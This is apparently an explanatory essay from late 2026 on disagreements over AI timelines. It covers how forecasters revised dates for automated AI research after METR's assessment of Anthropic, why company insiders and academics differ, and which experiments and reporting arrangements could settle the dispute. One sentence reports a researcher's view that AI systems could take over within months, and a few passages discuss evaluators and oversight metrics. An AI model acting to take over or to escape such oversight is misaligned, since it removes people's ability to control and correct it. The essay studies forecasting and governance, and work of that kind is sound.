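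In 2022 the superforecasters were the more cautious group, so the order seems to have reversed. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which the median superforecaster gave even odds of AGI by 2081. This looks like a move of decades, even allowing for the condition attached to the 2047 date. But the gap may have changed partly because the experts were drawn from different fields. The 2022 tournament recruited specialists in threats to humanity, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, who may have less reason to expect rapid progress.

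Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions about AI research and the companies that do it, but disagreed deeply in their written explanations. Some thought high share prices and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. With such different reasoning, their forecasts could easily diverge again when the next results arrive.

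Individual forecasts in the same survey varied widely. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that a 33% score meant solving five of the 15 problems, so the result was less dramatic than it sounded, but it still came about five years ahead of the median forecast.

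LEAP's spring survey closed on 11 May 2026, six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so the survey can't show whether that assessment moved the panel's forecasts closer together or further apart.

### The fastest forecasters change direction

The AI Futures Project has published more revisions to its forecasts than almost anyone, and not all in the same direction. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and other team members expected it later still. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo didn't expect even an "automated coder" until late 2029. That milestone, which comes well before superintelligence, is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

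In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their team's scenario and found that, measured by its numerical predictions, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace it described. Most of its other predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%. If progress had stayed at 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening entirely within 2027.

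Progress had therefore been slower than *AI 2027* described but faster than most experts and superforecasters had predicted. This gave both sides a reason to move closer together, and during 2025 they seem to have done so. Kokotajlo moved his dates later, while the panel raised its expectations. This is the clearest convergence on record, but it didn't last.

In 2026 the team's dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder up to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best researchers in the world and no AI.

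The largest revision came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their most important reason was METR's assessment. METR's estimates imply that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the team's forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

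Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
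| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but this is weaker support than it seems because every method relies partly on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst, all the dates would be too early. Some could also be too late, since their methods don't allow for AI speeding up its own development any further. The researchers accept that staff may overstate their productivity, and they have no firm explanation for why their own model was wrong.

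A sceptic could reasonably respond to the same surprise by trusting METR's figure of 1.7 less. The figure depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and someone whose existing view makes such a figure very unlikely has more reason to suspect an error. The weapons inspectors described by Acemoglu and colleagues reasoned the same way about their instruments. The AI Futures Project had less reason to distrust the figure because it already expected AI to speed up research and was surprised only by how soon this had happened.

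### Comparing dates for different milestones

Several other forecasters announced earlier dates that autumn. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

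These dates refer to different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI is worth more to a company than all its software engineers | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
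| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Comparing Kokotajlo's mid-2028 with the team's 2027 understates the change of mind, because the later forecast gives an earlier date to a harder milestone. Two forecasters can also differ in opposite directions on different milestones. One forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates fairly similar to Lifland's, but expected the automated coder a little sooner and AI that beats top experts a little later. The same person had first described these views differently, and admitted that they "aren't that stable on reflection".

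A rough comparison between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel is still possible. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a quarter of that probability falling by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance by then. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project's last milestone requires more ability than this, yet the team gave it at least a 35% chance of being reached before 2028.

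The two forecasts were made six months apart, and the AI Futures Project's assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap this large. The panel's experts and superforecasters may have moved closer to each other, but both groups are still far from the people who expect the fastest progress. That distance probably grew in November, unless the panel revised its forecasts just as sharply.

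The autumn's announcements also make it look as if more people changed their minds than did, since forecasters who keep the same view have little reason to announce it. Mowshowitz noted that there were still many sceptics, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. He also thought some people were now overreacting.

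A few sceptics have conceded points in public. The 2025 essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who used trends like METR's to justify short timelines, and its author has since added the note "It looks like I was wrong!" But one person's change of mind is weak evidence about sceptics as a group. When Erdil debated Kokotajlo after METR's assessment, Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was still less than half of Kokotajlo's.

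In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, forecasts also shifted while disagreement remained. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, AI researchers' combined forecasts for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. Yet AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, noted that individual researchers still disagreed a lot.

### Inside and outside the AI companies

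The AI Futures Project changed its forecast after learning what was happening inside Anthropic. People who work at such companies already expected faster progress, and 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues may help explain why. In those interviews, company staff were more confident than academics that AI research could be automated.

Everyone interviewed from the leading companies said their colleagues regularly discussed AI self-improvement and that these conversations were encouraged. Academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough about it. Interviewees who knew researchers in China and Europe described similar scepticism there.

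The split had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one interviewee at a leading company expected change to be gradual. The groups were small, with seven current company researchers and nine academics. The interviewers found ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, which might have introduced errors.

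Anthropic found a much larger gap in two surveys it ran in August 2026 and published as *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

### Do insiders know more, or believe more?

One explanation is that company researchers have seen evidence that others haven't, because they use models before release and watch unpublished experiments. One person Field and colleagues interviewed said that staff had repeatedly heard arguments for why progress would stop, then seen them proved false. If this explains the gap, the gap should shrink when outsiders get the same information, as Aumann's theorem would lead us to expect of people who started with the same prior.

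METR's assessment was a partial test of whether private information explained the gap between outsiders and company staff, because it gave outsiders a trusted summary of private data. The AI Futures Project and Patel then moved towards what staff had been saying, which suggests that private information was part of the reason. But Anthropic's surveys suggest it wasn't the whole reason. If the public simply didn't know how good AI was, it should have disagreed with the staff about the present as well as the future. The staff may still have had better information about how quickly unreleased models were improving.

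Incentives could also explain why company researchers are so optimistic. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies depend on investors, who reward big promises. The comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes a similar complaint about company heads. Some of their predicted dates have stayed the same distance away as time passed, which looks more like selling than forecasting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and about 20 months later was still predicting it in two to three years. Elon Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that self-driving cars were about a year away.

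Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than this suggests. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that interpreting their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Incentives also affect academics. One interviewee thought that university researchers avoided the subject partly for fear of losing funding. If investors reward confidence and reviewers reward doubt, company leaders and academics may both state views more extreme than their evidence supports, and a survey would overstate how much they really disagree.

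Self-selection would produce a gap between forecasts at companies and universities even if everyone were honest and had the same information. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies. Each move makes researchers at the company more optimistic on average and those at the university more sceptical, although nobody has changed their mind. Suppose ten researchers at a university give acceleration a 50% chance and ten give it 10%, for an average of 30%. If eight of the first group leave for AI companies, the university's average falls to about 17% without any new evidence.

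People who already expected rapid progress may have joined AI companies, so it is misleading to treat a widening gap between forecasts from companies and universities as a sign that evidence is dividing researchers. Rapid progress then happened, but the accuracy of company staff doesn't prove they had better information, since they may have expected it before they joined.

The four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views. They had seen private evidence and no longer had an employer's reasons to be optimistic, so a larger group like them could help separate the explanations. But researchers may leave because they disagree with their colleagues, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Following the same researchers from before they join a company until after they leave would be a better test. If they became more confident only after joining, selection couldn't be the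 main cause, although private information and the influence of colleagues would still be hard to tell apart.

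## What evidence could change minds on both sides?

METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to forecast automated researchers sooner, but a sceptic could reasonably doubt the figure behind the change. A piece of evidence is more likely to move both camps if it passes four tests:

1. The camps predict different results before anyone knows the answer.
2. The result bears on an assumption they disagree about, such as whether setting research directions is the same kind of work as coding.
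3. It arrives early enough for people to act before an intelligence explosion.
4. Outsiders can check it.

Few results so far pass all four. Both camps expected models to master SWE-bench, so high scores moved neither. METR's private evidence from Anthropic probably bears on several disputed assumptions, but outsiders can't check it. Six other kinds of evidence look more promising, partly because the two views predict different results:

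| Evidence | Acceleration view predicts | Plateau view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding research labour without adding computers | Progress keeps rising with labour | The gains soon stop |
| Randomised trials inside AI companies | Better models make whole projects much faster | Coding speeds up, but projects hardly do |
| Algorithmic progress with fixed computing power | It speeds up as AI does more of the research | It slows once AI has found the easy gains |
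| The work people still do | The list of human tasks shrinks faster and faster | Some tasks stay, or new ones replace them |
| Long projects with vague goals | AI masters them soon after well-specified ones | The gap lasts or widens |
| Skills outside AI research | AI learns new fields from little data | Each field needs its own costly data |

### Adding researchers without adding computers

Ho and Whitfill think economists have already learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Researchers could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

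Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary both labour and computing power, but admit this is expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling the labour would reveal little, however. The standard formula for combining two inputs shows why. With computing power weighted at two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's earlier example, it is:

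research effort = (⅓ × L^ρ + ⅔ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L and K are labour and computing power, as multiples of their starting levels, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^⅓ × K^⅔.) If K stays at 1, research effort grows by these factors:

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20 |
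| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

No manager could reliably tell a 30% gain from a 20% one, and a small experiment probably wouldn't reveal the difference either. With ten times the labour, the difference between 3.2 and 1.4 would be easy to detect. A company can't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could run ten times as many AI agents, as long as it counted the computing power they use separately from the computing power available for experiments.

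If the extra labour helped a lot, the plateau side could still say that the methods might fail in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking this takes the computing power of a full-size training run, which only a few companies have. If the extra labour helped little, the acceleration side could say that future agents will choose better experiments. That is plausible, since *TasteVal* found rapid improvement in this skill, but anyone who argues this should also predict how much better the next model will do.

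Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely. But AI can also improve data, for example by filtering it or by building the simulated tasks that models train on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering may give a one-time boost, whereas companies might be able to automate the building of tasks. If an experiment didn't measure these two kinds of improvement separately, both camps could cite its result as support for their view.

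Companies could run all these experiments now, before any explosion, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed results from the randomised experiment among the data they hoped to see. Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt that experiments will settle the whole question, because the models used to interpret the results may be wrong.

### Randomised trials inside AI companies

METR ran its trials outside the leading AI companies, and by the second trial many developers refused to work without AI. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the benefit of extra capability instead. A company could randomly assign its researchers either the newest model or an older one, so everyone would still have some AI help.

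Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives this kind of trial a target. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a trial comparing them would have to detect a 15% gain. The margin of error in METR's first trial, nearly 20 percentage points, is too wide for that. If the models were five points apart, the target would be roughly a doubling (1.15⁵), which a trial of ordinary size could detect.

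The two camps would have to agree on the threshold before seeing the result, or each could pick the one that suited it afterward. Other estimates of software progress put the threshold anywhere from 7% to 42% per point, which compounds over five points to a gain of between 1.4-fold and nearly sixfold. The trial should also measure whole projects, because gains on individual tasks overstate the gain in research as a whole.

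*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and mixed teams. If mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. If AI alone does as well as mixed teams on many kinds of research, it is harder to argue that people are essential.

The acceleration side could say a disappointing result came about because staff hadn't yet reorganised their work around the new model, and the plateau side could say an impressive one came about because the company chose projects that were easy to check. Repeating the trial with each new model, on projects both sides had approved, would weaken both excuses. For now, the evidence from inside the companies is mainly staff surveys and output figures.

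### Algorithmic progress with fixed computing power

One measure of algorithmic progress, or gains in software efficiency, is the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Outsiders can check this easily because the model is small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If AI can speed up research without bigger computers, this rate should rise.

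A rise might not last. By Amdahl's law, if AI improves only some of the processes in training, the others soon constrain further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary rise a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

The plateau side could therefore dismiss faster progress as a temporary burst. Companies could test this explanation by reporting which kinds of improvement were speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new model designs. If new designs also started arriving faster, the explanation would be much weaker. If progress stayed slow, the acceleration side could reply that researchers had little reason to look for methods that save computing power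 while the supply kept growing.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that efficiency measures how few resources AI needs to reach a known level, not the highest level it can reach. The resources needed to score 50% on a test might keep falling while the best score stayed at 75%. Progress on small models may also differ from progress on the largest ones, and companies keep most of their data on the largest models secret.

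### The work people still do

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the size of the tasks staff give AI, how often people have to step in, and the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose software that sorts activity on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work.

Hours of human work can be a misleading measure, because ten minutes spent choosing a direction may matter more than a day of reviewing code. The number of staff is even harder to interpret. As AI takes over other work, the remaining human work becomes more valuable, so a company might hire more researchers shortly before it stops needing any. Both camps could therefore cite a growing workforce as evidence for their view.

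A more useful form of evidence would be a list, published by a company every six months, of the research tasks its AI couldn't do and how long each had been on the list. On the acceleration view, tasks should drop off sooner and sooner. If Amdahl's law is the better model, a few should stay for years. If the expanding-pie model is right, new tasks should keep replacing old ones. The plateau side could still point to a task that nobody had listed, but readers would see how often it had done so before. If the acceleration side said that the last tasks were about to drop off, readers could check later lists.

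This evidence may come too late. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measurements. Anthropic has published the share of work done with only high-level supervision, which is a start, but that figure doesn't show which tasks people still have to do.

### Long projects with vague goals

In METR's pilot survey, the gap between experts and superforecasters almost disappeared when both groups supposed that AI could do open-ended, month-long research projects. Whether AI can do such projects is therefore clearly relevant to the dispute, but it is hard to test. Toner and colleagues note that evaluators mostly use clean tasks because these are easier to specify and score. Even OpenAI's GDPval, which covers hundreds of tasks from 44 occupations, gives a model one attempt at each, so it doesn't test whether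 the model can gather context or improve its work over several drafts.

In a better test, the two camps would choose the projects together, people and AI systems would both do them, and experts would judge the results without knowing who had done which. Choosing the projects in advance would make it harder for the plateau side to say after an AI success that the goals had been clear all along. The AI systems would also need everything the people had, such as records of past experiments, or the acceleration side could blame an AI failure on missing context.

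Evidence from month-long projects might come too late. In their essay on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, when full automation could be close. Shorter projects would give earlier warning. Evaluators could record when AI first succeeds at well-specified projects of a day, a week and two weeks, and when it first succeeds at vague projects of the same lengths. If the delay between the two stayed constant or shrank as projects got longer, that would favour the acceleration view, while a growing delay would favour the plateau view.

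By December 2026, only parts of such a test existed, including METR's evaluation-design task and Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviews of AI-written papers. Neither shows how the delay is changing.

### Skills outside AI research

Evidence about other fields mainly helps show what an acceleration would lead to. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate AI progress by themselves while broad ones lagged behind. An AI system that was brilliant at AI research but poor at running a factory would therefore confirm part of what each camp expects.

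Toner and colleagues would measure whether AI needs fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task as it takes over more AI research. They would also track how much skill carries over from simulations to the real world, and how well companies can automate data collection. Outsiders can already see one sign in OpenAI's practice of sending engineers to work directly with customers, including Iowa farmers through a project with the tractor maker John Deere. If each new industry needed fewer months of this work than the last, skills would seem to be transferring, but if the number stayed the same, the plateau side's account would look better.

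Either side could still explain away an unfavorable result. If the model succeeded, the plateau side could say that the new field resembled the training data, so a good test needs a task invented after the model finished training. If the model failed, the acceleration side could say that a more capable model would need less data. Comparing successive models would test that claim, but Toner and colleagues found few good measures of how quickly AI learns something new.

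### Leading and trailing indicators

Toner and colleagues sort their indicators into three groups, which differ in whether they tend to change before AI takes over more research (leading) or afterwards (trailing). Broad abilities, such as finishing long tasks, handling messy ones and learning new skills on the job, may be leading indicators, because AI probably needs them to do most research. Benchmarks of research tasks may also lead, because AI has to be able to do a task before companies rely on it. Signs inside the companies, such as spending, hiring, and the gap between the models that staff use and those that the public can buy, reflect real work but tend to trail it.

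Toner and colleagues consider three indicators especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Anthropic's staff polls are a reason to be careful with these impressions.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Four of them concern only how well people can oversee AI. The other ten bear on how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving:

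| Metric | Leading or trailing | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Leading | High | Low |
| Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | Leading | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Trailing | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff estimates of productivity gains | Trailing | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Trailing | Moderate | Low to moderate |
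| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Trailing | Low to moderate | High |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Trailing | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How a company divides its computing power | Trailing | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Trailing | High | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | Trailing | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

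Benchmark scores and staff surveys are the easiest evidence to publish, but the two camps already interpret them differently. Data on how a company divides its computing power would be more useful to economists, but publishing it would reveal the company's strategy to competitors.

Cunningham and colleagues list data they would like companies to collect and share. Their three biggest unknowns are how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AIs that do research, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. They would also like staff numbers by role and seniority, the computing power used to train models since 2024, and interviews with staff about what AI still does badly.

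Of the numbers on the list, the share of research spending that goes to running copies of the AI could be especially informative. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an extra point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as running 15% to 35% more copies, and the effect of those copies on research depends on this share. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be at least about half under the higher estimate and practically all under the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on the share but thought it was probably still low. If a company reported 5%, the plateau side would have a good argument that the feedback loop was still weak, whereas a figure of 60% would make that argument much harder to maintain. The calculation assumes that companies spend their money where it helps most, and it relies on estimates from older models.

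### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Toner and colleagues call these releases patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the data, some of it would help competitors, and companies may select figures that appeal to investors. METR researchers said in July 2026 that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more.

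Embedded evaluators have had better access since the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff similar access to its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

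These arrangements give outsiders a trusted summary, but outsiders still can't check the data. Evaluators could partly solve this by answering questions that both camps had written in advance. For example, they could report whether a company spends more than half of its research budget on running AI systems as researchers, without giving the exact figure. A competitor would learn much less from that answer than from the full budget, so the company would have less reason to redact it.

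In their essay on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues go further and recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to give standardised reports to officials and outside auditors. Most of the relevant data exist only inside the companies, and current rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report. Shared definitions would also make the companies' figures comparable.

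The case against mandatory reporting is partly practical. Some people with government experience told the CSET workshop that companies were already willing to share information informally. A legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what staff say, and the law might keep requiring companies to report indicators that were no longer useful. Companies might also understate their automation for fear of regulation, so somebody would have to check the reports.

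Confidential reports or industry-wide totals would protect commercial secrets. But officials could learn a lot without the public argument changing, because the public would not see the confidential reports, and a total can hide one company that is accelerating. A short list of required indicators that regulators update every year and auditors check would avoid some of these problems. It would help settle the dispute only if the public also learned the answers to a few questions that divide the camps.

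### A sample agreement

Even good evidence can fail to change minds if people decide what it means after seeing it. Alice and Bob, the imaginary forecasters who put the probability of a sharp acceleration at 60% and 10%, could prevent this by writing down how they would respond to the evidence before they see it.

Suppose that an AI company agrees to give half of its small research teams, chosen at random, ten times as much AI labour for three months. All the teams keep the same computing budget for experiments. An embedded evaluator measures how much each group improves the efficiency of a fixed training task, and publishes how many times more progress the teams with extra labour made. Alice and Bob record how probable each result is if acceleration is coming and if it isn't. The numbers are invented:

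| Progress with extra labour | Alice: if coming / if not | Bob: if coming / if not | Alice moves to | Bob moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 10% / 50% | 20% / 60% | 23% | 4% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 times | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 60% | 10% |
| More than 2.5 times | 60% / 20% | 50% / 10% | 82% | 36% |

Alice's likelihood ratio for the highest result is 3, and Bob's is 5. Their forecasts are now 50 percentage points apart. That gap would shrink to about 46 points after the highest result and about 20 after the lowest, and the middle result would leave it unchanged. They can expect the trial to bring them closer because Alice gives the highest result a 44% chance and Bob 14%.

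They should also record in advance the objections they might raise to the result. If Bob might object that the new methods won't work in larger models, he could agree that the evaluator will retest the best five with 100 times the computing power, and that he will drop the objection if at least three keep most of their advantage. If Alice might object that the agents chose poor experiments, she would have to say now what result she expects from the next generation of models, and accept a second trial.

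Alice and Bob should commit to likelihood ratios rather than final probabilities, because other news will probably arrive before the result does. If that news had already moved Bob to 20%, a ratio of 5 would take him to 56%. They also need a deadline, and a rule that neither changes their estimate if the company cancels the trial for reasons unrelated to its results.

Nobody can force Bob to change his mind, and he would be right to give the result less weight if he discovered a flaw in the trial that neither of them had foreseen. But if he stayed at 10% after the highest result, he would have to say which of his recorded probabilities had been wrong and why.
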